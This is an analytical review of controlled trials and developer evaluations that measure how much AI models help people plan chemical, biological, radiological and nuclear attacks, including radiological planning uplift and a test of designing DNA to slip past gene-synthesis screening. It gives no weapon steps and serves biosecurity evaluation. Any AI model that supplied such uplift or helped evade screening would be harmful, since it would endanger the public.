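Past plots show what attackers lacked, but nearly all of them took place before chatbots were very useful. In a trial published in July 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested what AI adds for all four weapon types. Most earlier trials covered only biology, so this one is the best direct comparison between weapons so far. The trial compared written plans, and only the radiological plans met its rule for material uplift.

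### The participants and the three groups

Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people through professors, university mailing lists and social media. Over 2,000 registered, and the final sample was 527 non-experts. That sample is large for the field. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, discussed 16 uplift studies with the people who ran them, and the median study had 110 participants.

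The researchers matched each participant to a weapon according to their coursework, then put them in one of three groups. The search group spent a six-hour day writing an attack plan with an ordinary search engine. The AI group spent the same time writing one with the model. The revision group wrote a plan with the search engine, then returned for a four-hour session to improve it with the model. The researchers balanced chatbot experience across the groups as far as they could, because a group with many practised users could have made the model look more helpful than it was.

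Everyone working on the same weapon had the same target and the same harmful material, and planned only how to carry out the attack. This makes the plans easier to compare, but it means the trial can't show whether AI helps people choose a weapon that suits them.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether AI helps people plan from scratch, which they call generative uplift, by comparing the AI group's plans with every plan written with only a search engine, including the revision group's first drafts. They tested whether AI helps people improve an existing plan, which they call revisionist uplift, by comparing the revision group's final plans with those first drafts.

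Some of the improvement between drafts and revisions could have come from the extra time. The revision group had four more hours and a fresh look at its own work, and nobody revised a plan without the model. A fourth group that revised its plans with only a search engine would have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the extra time.

The published group sizes add up to 531, not 527. Gupta and colleagues don't explain the difference, but four people could hardly change the results. The size of the radiological AI group matters more, because it had only 35 people while the other 11 groups had 42 to 49. If weaker participants dropped out of that group, its average score would have risen without any help from AI. Gupta and colleagues don't report dropout numbers for each group.

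### How experts graded the plans

A pool of 67 experts graded the plans without knowing which authors had used AI. Staff first removed remarks that would have revealed this, such as "the LLM told me". At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan, and another expert also graded it if their scores were far apart.

Technical experts scored each stage for accuracy and completeness on an 11-point scale and estimated its chance of success. Operational experts, with backgrounds in areas such as terrorism research, intelligence and policing, estimated the attacker's chances of managing the non-scientific work and avoiding the security forces. Both panels also estimated the chance that the whole plan would deliver the weapon and, except for the nuclear plans, the chance that it would cause mass casualties.

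Blind grading stops experts from deliberately favouring one group, but good writing can still impress them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise scores through fluent or lengthy text without making people more capable. Gupta and colleagues reduced this risk by telling technical experts not to penalise brief notes that covered the necessary steps.

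### The rule for material uplift

Gupta and colleagues counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's range, which is one point on the 11-point scales or ten percentage points on the estimates of success. The gain had to meet both conditions in plans written from scratch and in revised plans.

Suppose plans written with a search engine averaged 40% on one measure, plans written with AI averaged 53%, and revising the search-engine plans with AI raised their average to 48%. The model would fail the rule because revision added only eight points, even if both gains were significant.

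The significance cutoff also has to account for the number of measures, because some will differ between groups by luck. If 20 unrelated measures each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Gupta and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the cutoff for each would fall from 5% to 0.25%, below the 0.5% that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about AI.

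In another respect the rule is lenient, because a gain on one measure at one stage is enough to count as material uplift. The experts scored each stage as if the attacker had already completed the earlier ones, so good advice about delivery could meet the rule even if the attacker had no way to get the weapon material. The rule can therefore detect better plans, but not whether AI eased the binding constraint.

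AI may still have helped people plan attacks with a weapon type that fails the rule. Suppose scores on one measure have a standard deviation of 20 points and AI truly adds 10. With 45 people in the AI group, 92 in the comparison group and a correction for 20 tests, the trial would have only about a 40% chance of finding that gain significant. To meet the rule, it would also have to find a gain in the revised plans. A broad improvement has more chances to show up when there are many measures, but the trial could easily miss a modest one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, calls for researchers to make clear what their sample is too small to show.

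### The results by weapon

In their trial, Gupta and colleagues tested for each part of the threshold that Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets for these weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it gives expert-level, interactive instruction that provides material uplift over public tools and would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". Amazon says it won't release such a model without appropriate safeguards.

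The table gives the main results, with thresholds in brackets. Each estimate is the lower of the two panels' averages for plans made with the model's help. Gupta and colleagues set the thresholds from the record of past plots and, for the nuclear scenario, past thefts of material.

| Weapon | Participants | Met the uplift rule | Instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
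|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | 139 | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | 120 | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear (smuggling only) | 135 | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

The model's instruction counted as expert-level if it matched that of someone with a relevant doctorate and experience teaching beginners. The share of ratings at that level passed the 10% threshold for all four weapons. Another test searched the conversations for keywords that indicate practical scientific instructions. It found such instructions for at least 96% of plans with every weapon, so it can't distinguish between weapons.

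Neither of these tests measures uplift, because neither has a comparison group. The chemical result shows why one is needed. The model gave expert-level instruction in most cases, but the scientific parts of the chemical plans were not materially better than those written with a search engine. Much of that instruction may have covered things people could look up anyway.

The gap between the chemical and biological ratings is hard to interpret because different experts gave them, and the biologists may have been stricter. Differences in strictness explain less well the gap between 68% for radiological and 26% for nuclear instruction, since largely the same technical experts graded both.

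Chemical plans did improve operationally, but only when people revised an existing plan, and the gain fell just short of meeting the rule. The extra four hours might explain some of the gain. Gupta and colleagues also found that, for at least one weapon, the model made either new or revised plans significantly better and the other type significantly worse. They don't say which weapon. A trial that tested only one type of planning could therefore have given a misleading answer.

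### Whether the radiological plans really met the rule

Gupta and colleagues mark radiological plans as meeting the uplift rule, but they describe significant technical gains in plans written from scratch and mention none in revised plans. Gains in new plans alone would not satisfy the rule as written. Perhaps the revised plans also passed and the description is incomplete, or perhaps the researchers applied the rule more loosely than they stated it.

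The gap between the two types of plan is more noticeable in the technical experts' estimates. They gave radiological plans written from scratch with AI a 28% chance of delivery, but plans revised with AI only 17%, although the revisers had spent more time in total. The revisers may have stuck with a poor first idea and asked the model only to polish it. The safest conclusion is that AI helped non-experts write better radiological plans from scratch, but whether it helped them improve existing plans is uncertain.

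It is also unclear whether the result crosses Amazon's threshold. The radiological plans passed every test in the table, but Gupta and colleagues summarise the trial as "below threshold overall", with radiological "slightly above". Amazon's threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon", so one type of weapon seems enough to cross it.

After the finding, Amazon added training data aimed at the radiological problem and updated its content filters. In follow-up tests with the same framework, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Gupta and colleagues give no figures for the follow-up, so readers can't tell how many people took part or how far the scores fell. A result that only just exceeds a threshold will also often come out lower on a retest by chance. Even if the new safeguards worked, someone could still get the same help from another model that lacks them.

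### Comparing estimates with history

The thresholds for delivery and mass casualties are the weakest part of the design. They follow past success rates, so they are lowest for the weapons that plotters have found hardest to use. A plan with a 23% chance of delivery passes easily for a radiological weapon, because only 7% of past radiological plots led to a release, but it would fail for a chemical or biological one. The radiological plans therefore did well on this test partly because past plotters did badly.

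The probabilities are also expert estimates rather than observed success rates. The technical experts gave chemical plans an 11% chance of delivering the weapon and the same chance of causing mass casualties. They apparently expected almost every successful release to hurt at least 100 people, whereas only about 5% of past chemical releases did. Many past plotters had smaller ambitions than the attacker in the scenario, which could explain part of the difference. The experts may also have overrated the plans.

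For radiological weapons, the estimate of 21% and the historical threshold of 2% are also based on slightly different definitions of success. The scenario required the attacker to expose at least 100 people to dangerous radiation, which is easier than causing 100 deaths or injuries that a database would record.

The answer also depends on the choice of experts. Technical experts put the chance of mass casualties from the biological plans at 2.6%, while operational experts put it at 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure, which is below the 4% threshold, but the higher figure is nearly five times the threshold. The historical comparison is therefore poor evidence about how dangerous any of these plans were. The comparison between groups is more useful because the same experts graded both groups.

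### How the results fit the argument from scarce inputs

The chemical result is roughly what the argument implies for untrained people, because AI assistance did not materially improve the technical parts of their plans compared with a search engine.

The nuclear result also fits the argument, but it is a weak test. A large improvement in the plans would have fit equally well, since a better plan does not supply fissile material.

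The biological result is harder to reconcile with the argument. If know-how is the scarce input in biology, AI should at least have improved what non-experts wrote, but biological plans showed the least uplift of the four weapon types. The missing know-how may be mostly manual. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) states that skill, more than knowledge, is often the main barrier for untrained people. This could explain why experts gave the plans little chance of success, but not why the plans didn't become materially more accurate or complete, because those scores depend only on what people wrote.

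The model's safeguards may be a better explanation. Gupta and colleagues don't name the model, but six months earlier Amazon had described what seems to be the same trial or a related one. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nemesys Insights ran an uplift study of Nova 2.0 Lite with nearly 800 participants. That study also found uplift only for radiological weapons. Krishna and colleagues say the results for the other three weapons confirm that Amazon's existing safety systems work.

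If they are right, the model may have withheld biological help that it was capable of giving. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on a hard test of troubleshooting virology protocols, on which expert virologists average 22.1%, so it doesn't seem to have lacked knowledge of the subject. Amazon's framework distinguishes tests of a model's maximum capability from tests of its safeguards, but Gupta and colleagues don't say which kind theirs was. The model can't have refused everything, since keyword matching found practical scientific instructions for 96% of the biological plans, but it could have left out the most useful parts.

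If the obstacle is a lack of manual skill, even a more capable or less guarded model would do little for an untrained person. If the safeguards explain the result, an open-weight model with the same knowledge and no safeguards could give biological uplift that this trial didn't detect. Repeating the trial with the safeguards switched off would help show which explanation is right.

Gupta and colleagues don't explain the radiological result either, and they list finding its cause as a high priority. The safeguards could account for it too. If developers worry more about chemical and biological weapons, their filters may catch fewer radiological questions. The uplift disappeared after Amazon strengthened its filters, which would fit this explanation, but stronger filters would reduce the uplift whatever its cause. The researchers could check by counting how often the model refused to help with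 each weapon in the 6,829 conversations they recorded.

The radiological task may also suit a chatbot better. Its production chain is shorter, with no separate weaponisation stage, so a beginner has fewer difficult steps to get wrong. Useful information about radiation may be more scattered or harder for a beginner to follow, which would make a search engine less helpful by comparison. The result could also be due to chance, particularly because the AI group was small. None of these explanations implies that the participants could have obtained a radioactive source.

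### What the trial left out

Each weapon type had only one scenario, and a different target or material might have changed the order of the results. The findings therefore reflect the four specific tasks as much as the weapon types. The nuclear scenario is the least comparable because its attacker had ten times the budget of the others and a different life history.

The participants also differed between weapons, since only the nuclear scenario had no coursework requirement. Comparing groups within each weapon is reasonably fair, but comparing weapons is less so because participants were not randomly assigned to them.

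Time limits probably affected the results too. A real attacker could spend months reading, and might eventually learn through a search engine much of what a model can explain in an afternoon. A gain after six hours may therefore mean only that AI helps people do faster what they could eventually have done without it. A longer trial might also have found more uplift, since participants could have used the model to work through problems they hadn't noticed in the first six hours.

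*STREAM (ChemBio)* identifies two other problems that could affect almost any trial like this. Search engines increasingly include AI answers, which can give the comparison group some of the help it is supposed to lack. Gupta and colleagues tried to avoid this by specifying a "traditional" search engine. Incentives can also have a large effect on how well people do, and volunteers pretending to be terrorists have less reason to persist than real attackers do.

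The trial excluded people with a relevant degree, so it can't test the prediction that trained biologists gain more from AI than beginners do. It also can't show what AI would add to an organised group or a state. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 article from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model. A first step would be to repeat this trial with graduates in relevant fields, who could ask better questions and notice more of the model's mistakes.

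No one carried out a plan either. Experts can judge whether a step is correct on paper, but they can only guess whether a particular beginner would manage it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this limit applies to all research on such attacks. Researchers can partly overcome it by having people do harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills, which is easiest to arrange in biology.

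## Controlled trials in biology: written plans and laboratory work

Trials in biology suggest that AI helps untrained people a lot with problems they can solve on a computer and much less with laboratory work. But the two laboratory trials described below used models from 2025 or earlier, and neither included trained biologists.

### Early trials of written plans

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published a trial in which 15 teams of three people planned biological attacks, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were, and the researchers concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk.

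OpenAI tested 50 biology experts and 50 students the same year. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that GPT-4 improved accuracy at most mildly compared with the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. On a ten-point scale, the experts gained 0.88 points and the students 0.25.

Walsh (2024) warned that neither result was conclusive, given the limits of both trials. With 15 teams, for example, one unusually able team could noticeably change a group's average.

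Anthropic reported a much larger effect in 2025. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as plans written with only the internet, although the groups were small. Plans that score higher may still not work. In an Anthropic trial of an earlier model that year, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

Models improved between 2024 and 2025, which may explain why Anthropic found more uplift. But the trials also used different tasks, participants and scoring, so they can't show how much of the difference came from better models.

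### Biology problems on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests, including laboratory troubleshooting and computer-based design work. Some novices had only the internet, while others could also use several AI models from 2025 and compare the models' answers. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

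In the main result, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI, making them about three and a half times as likely to be right. The reported figure, "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds, which are right answers divided by wrong ones.

Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four tests where Zhang and colleagues could compare them. On one test of virology troubleshooting, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have been less time than the novices had. Nobody tested experts with AI, so the comparison doesn't show which group AI helps more.

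Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, AI alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. The novices evidently missed some of the available help, perhaps by asking poor questions or rejecting good answers.

AI did not help the novices on one long virology task, where the AI group scored 53% and the internet group 58%. Everyone had received the key research paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the need for AI. If so, part of AI's benefit on the other tasks may have come from helping novices find the right information. The evidence is weak, though, because some models refused to help with this task and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

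The study also had few participants, though it covered many questions. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice tests, switching between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each.

Safeguards seem to have made little difference, since about 90% of the participants who used AI showed no sign of trouble getting past them. This fits the suggestion that stronger safeguards hid some biological uplift in the four-weapon trial, but the two trials used different models and tasks.

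### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether gains like these carry over to practical work. In the summer of 2025 they brought 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into a working laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Half came from biological sciences, so these "novices" were new to laboratory work but may have known some biology.

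The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and AI. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, from August, GPT-5. The developers' safety filters were off, so filtering can't explain a lack of uplift.

Participants worked alone on five tasks. The three core tasks together represented making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus that can't reproduce on its own. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, set a goal for each task and left participants to work out how to reach it. Assessors checked the results without knowing who had used AI.

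| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as their main measure. Four people in the AI group completed all three, compared with five in the internet group. This difference means very little, because two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

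The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. At the actual success rate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

An analysis that was not planned in advance combined the results from all five tasks. It suggested that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made people somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful. The analysis gave an 86% probability that AI helps at least a little.

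The clearest benefit was in growing cells. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner, and among those who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so the same people's success counts several times.

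Individual ability may have mattered more than AI on the hardest tasks. About 18% of the internet group assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus. If success at the two tasks were independent, about 2% would have done both, but 6.6% did. The AI group showed the same pattern, with 5.2% doing both instead of the expected 3%. A few people in each group were apparently good at both tasks, so multiplying the success rates for each stage gives a misleading estimate of how many people would complete them all.

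Without AI, more than half the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, which biologists usually learn to do from an experienced colleague. This result is also relevant to the dispute over tacit knowledge, because some laboratory skills are evidently easier to learn without a teacher than experts assume.

A smaller trial had mixed results too. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. None of them had done such work before. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

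If AI made no difference, the AI group would still come out ahead by at least this much about a quarter of the time by chance. Staff also helped people who got stuck. The pilot is therefore more useful for showing how people use AI in a laboratory than for estimating uplift.

### How much of the failure was the AI's fault

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reexamined the conversations and notebooks of the laboratory trial's participants. Their analysis cast doubt on one interpretation of the trial, that AI gave good advice but the novices lacked the skill to follow it.

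Rodriguez and colleagues looked at the DNA assembly task, in which people first chose materials and a method, a step they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 asked for materials, and 56 of them were counted as choosing correctly in the original analysis. But many had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones. By Rodriguez and colleagues' count, only 29 people used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

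The success rate for the practical part was therefore about 41%, not the 21% implied by the original count. Roughly half of the people who asked for materials failed because of a choice they could have gotten right without using any equipment, and the models often gave them bad advice about it.

Better models could make a large difference here. If AI had led all 60 people to the right choice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32% instead of 16%. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better than average at practical work. Participants would still have had to produce the virus, which 82% of the AI group failed to do.

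Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift. No published laboratory trial seems to have tested this with 2026 models yet, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to what novices could do with AI now.

Newer models still struggle with some laboratory decisions. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI systems the records of 20 real research projects up to a particular point and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The test compares their answers with what the original laboratory did, so a different but equally good decision may score lower.

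### Why gains on a computer shrink in the laboratory

A computer test usually ends when someone gives the right answer, whereas in a laboratory people have to act on each answer and get a whole series of steps right. Tripling someone's accuracy is a large improvement on a test, but a person who is still wrong most of the time will probably fail at a long task. They may also not realize why they failed. In the computer-based study, novices with AI who said they were completely certain were right only about 45% of the time.

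Computer tests also tend to describe the problem clearly, while people in a laboratory have to spot it themselves. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, notes that many tests use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which may be less ambiguous than ordinary results. A beginner's blurred photograph of a failed experiment is much harder to interpret.

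The equipment causes similar problems. During preparations for the Los Alamos pilot, an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. An experienced scientist would ignore this, but a beginner might lose an hour looking for the button.

Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped with visual problems. Better training in how to use AI might have increased the uplift, although the people who used it most did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

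Robots could eventually remove some of the need for manual skill. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. The experiments did not test whether a novice could set up such a robot or recover from a failure.

### Whether trained people gain more

These explanations suggest that someone with laboratory experience would lose less of the benefit of AI when moving from written plans to laboratory work. Chan and colleagues likewise argue that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices. Experts could use AI to move into a neighbouring field, while someone already working in the relevant field would mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting.

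The test by Reilly and colleagues gives this some indirect support. The AI systems rarely chose the right next experiment by themselves, but a one-sentence hint showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. A trained biologist is more likely than a novice to know which hint to give.

In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more than students, although neither gain was statistically significant. Chan and colleagues also cite CRISPR-GPT, an AI system that helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. This shows that people with some training can put such help into practice, but not how well they would have done without it.

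On the other hand, trained people may have less to gain because they already know much of what a model can tell them. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI's benefit depended on prior biology experience. But they could check this only for the task of growing cells, and nearly all the participants had very little experience.

No published laboratory trial seems to compare how much AI helps novices with how much it helps trained biologists. Such a trial would need novices and biologists, with and without AI, doing work hard enough that the biologists sometimes fail. It would also have to be large, because detecting a difference between two gains takes about four times as many people as detecting one gain of the same size. The existing trial was too small to measure even one gain precisely.

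The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, according to a post by one of its leaders for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Four major AI models came out while it was running. He considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and expects trials with experts to be more difficult because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define.

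Until someone runs such a trial, the claim that trained biologists gain the most practical ability from AI remains a plausible inference. The evidence about untrained people is stronger. Mid-2025 models probably helped them somewhat with individual laboratory tasks, but didn't reliably get them through the whole series of tasks. The participants also had a laboratory, materials and eight weeks of paid time, which an untrained attacker would have to obtain.

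### Why other weapons lack similar trials

Hands-on trials of AI assistance appear to be scarce or absent for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, probably mainly because biology has better harmless substitutes. Many of the techniques for handling a dangerous virus also work with a harmless one, so researchers can test people's skills without using the dangerous virus.

Safety rules are harder to satisfy in chemistry. The Los Alamos researchers argue that a trial with beginners must avoid hazardous materials and ensure that no likely mistake could create any, even from harmless ingredients. That rules out a lot of chemistry, where a beginner's mistake could cause a fire or release a toxic gas.

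The Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on warfare agents also mean researchers could hardly ask volunteers to make one. They could use harmless reactions that require similar skills. Active Site's summary of its eight-week trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, names chemical synthesis as a possible extension. Existing work in chemistry mostly shows what AI can do with robots. In one experiment that Chan and colleagues describe, a system called Coscientist used GPT-4 to plan and run ordinary reactions on automated equipment. The experiment can't measure uplift because it had no comparison group of people working with only the internet.

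For radiological weapons, volunteers could practise with dummy sources, but this wouldn't test whether they could get a real one. Using real sources would require a licence and expose people to radiation for little scientific benefit.

A nuclear trial would be even less informative. Researchers could not lawfully give volunteers fissile material, and if they did, they would remove the obstacle that stops real groups. Much of the design information is also secret, so they could not publish a realistic test of it.

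Biology therefore has the best evidence partly because it is the easiest of the four weapon types to study safely. The number of trials does not show which weapon is most dangerous, and the lack of chemical trials does not show that AI gives chemists little help. The most useful addition would be a trial with harmless reactions, open to both beginners and trained chemists, because chemical attacks are the most common of the four and past attackers often struggled with production.

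## Developers' tests and thresholds, and recorded misuse

Anthropic and OpenAI test their models mostly for biological risks. Their main weapons thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons but not radiological or nuclear ones. In the misuse cases described below, the people closest to biological weapons work were trained scientists. None of the cases shows AI leading to a working CBRN weapon.

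### How developers pair weapons with attackers

Developers decide in advance which capabilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model Anthropic offers only to vetted users, defines the company's two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate STEM degree, obtain and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It meets CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists to develop and deploy a new weapon.

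OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has a lower threshold for beginners and known weapons and a higher one for experts and new weapons. Other large developers divide the problem differently. The table includes Amazon's threshold and those in Google DeepMind's and Meta's 2025 frameworks.

| Threshold | Weapons | Attacker | Help the model must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Known chemical or biological | People with a basic technical background | Significant help to obtain and use a weapon |
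| Anthropic, CB-2 | New chemical or biological | Well-resourced team | Replace a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI, High | Known chemical or biological | Anyone with a basic background in the relevant field | Meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Mainly new biological | An expert, or nobody | Enable a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the technical work itself |
| Amazon | All four types | Non-expert | Expert-level teaching that lets them reliably make and use a weapon |
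| Google DeepMind | All four types | People with low to medium resources | Enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta, lower | Known chemical or biological, medium impact | People with low or moderate skill | Make possible an attack that they could not otherwise carry out |
| Meta, higher | High-impact biological, known or new | Highly skilled people | The same |

Each company defines "beginner" differently, so a finding that a model does or doesn't help "non-experts" can refer to quite different people. A computer science graduate who knows no biology has a basic technical background in Anthropic's sense, but OpenAI requires the background to be relevant. A biology graduate can therefore be a "novice" for OpenAI, yet Gupta and colleagues excluded such graduates from Amazon's trial because they already knew too much.

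Anthropic's two thresholds also leave a gap. CB-1 concerns people with a basic background, and CB-2 concerns new weapons. Aum Shinrikyo would fall between them, because its chief biologist had done doctoral work but the cult wanted known weapons. The CB-1 filters apply to everyone, so a similar group would still face them, but a test built around either threshold might not measure how much AI would help that group. Meta's higher threshold does cover skilled people who want a known biological weapon.

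None of the thresholds mentions access to material, so they treat a driver who moves radioactive sources like any other non-expert.

### Why OpenAI tracks only two of the four

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, put all four weapon types in one category. In April 2025 the company kept biological and chemical risks among those it tracks most closely and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a "research category". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes research categories as areas that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet the company's criteria for tracking.

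There are five criteria. AI must have a plausible way to cause the harm, and the relevant capability must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be "net new", meaning that the same attacker could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

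OpenAI doesn't explain which criteria nuclear and radiological weapons fail. A dirty bomb would probably fail on severity, since Bunn puts the likely cost in the tens of billions of dollars. A nuclear explosion would be severe enough, but it is hard to see how a chatbot could plausibly cause one if the attacker has no fissile material. Measurement is also a problem because a realistic test would involve classified information.

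Chemical weapons don't clearly meet the criteria either. Very few past chemical attacks hurt even 100 people, so only an attack far outside the historical record would be severe by OpenAI's definition. OpenAI expects that biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones. Grouping the two together makes sense as a precaution, but it isn't evidence that the risks are similar in size.

The fixed 2021 baseline is a strength because it keeps the capability threshold from rising with each new release. But other developers can still affect how much protection OpenAI provides. OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, though it promises to check first that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

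### What Anthropic tested in 2026

Anthropic's published tests vary a lot by weapon and by model. The company released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July and the one for Mythos 5.1 in September.

| Weapon | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Automated tests | Automated tests, expert ratings and planning exercises |
| Chemical | No dedicated expert testing | Ratings from three chemistry experts |
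| Radiological and nuclear | No section | No section |

Anthropic tested Opus 5 less because it judged the model no more dangerous than one it had already examined. It relied on monitoring and filters for chemical risks.

On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Mythos 5.1 scored 58% and Opus 5 scored 55%, while human experts average 22%. Both models also passed Anthropic's benchmark of 0.80 on two long tasks about planning how to obtain a virus. But the models worked alone on these tests. In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices often did worse with AI than the AI did by itself, so the scores probably overstate what a beginner could achieve with AI, even on written tasks.

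Anthropic's verdict on CB-1 is also more cautious than the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card suggests. The summary says that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but the detailed section says that this is hard to establish and that the company treats earlier models as having them as a precaution. The label indicates which safeguards apply, but it does not prove that a science graduate could build a weapon with the model's help.

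One automated test asks whether a model can design DNA that gets past the screening systems of gene synthesis companies. In July, a model reached "high concern" if it evaded every screening method for at least one dangerous organism. In the September card, it had to meet all the grading criteria for all ten organisms with every method. That is a much higher threshold, and the change makes it harder to tell whether models are becoming more dangerous. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work. Brent and McKelvey warn that inadequate benchmarks can create a false sense of security.

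The expert ratings of Mythos 5.1 are more informative. Experts tried to plan catastrophic attacks using a version without the usual safeguards, then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2 (saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields), and no expert gave it a 4.

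The experts considered most of the resulting plans feasible. Members of Anthropic's STEM fellowship tried to design a new or enhanced agent, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible. The fellows also found they needed their own subject knowledge to get useful answers. Reviewers found serious numerical mistakes in the model's advice, and Anthropic says users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. This supports the view that trained people gain more from AI than beginners do, although the study had no group working without AI.

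Another exercise paired five PhD biologists with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Some of the biologists were experts in plant disease and others were general microbiologists, but graders couldn't reliably tell which group had written a plan. The best team with a general microbiologist beat one of the teams with a plant disease expert on every measure.

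That is some evidence that AI can help a trained biologist move into a neighbouring field, as Aum's chief biologist had tried to do. But there were only five teams, and the generalists might have done well without AI. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but every team had AI, so their opinion was not tested.

### Helping a strong team without replacing an expert

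In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who otherwise lacked the ability.

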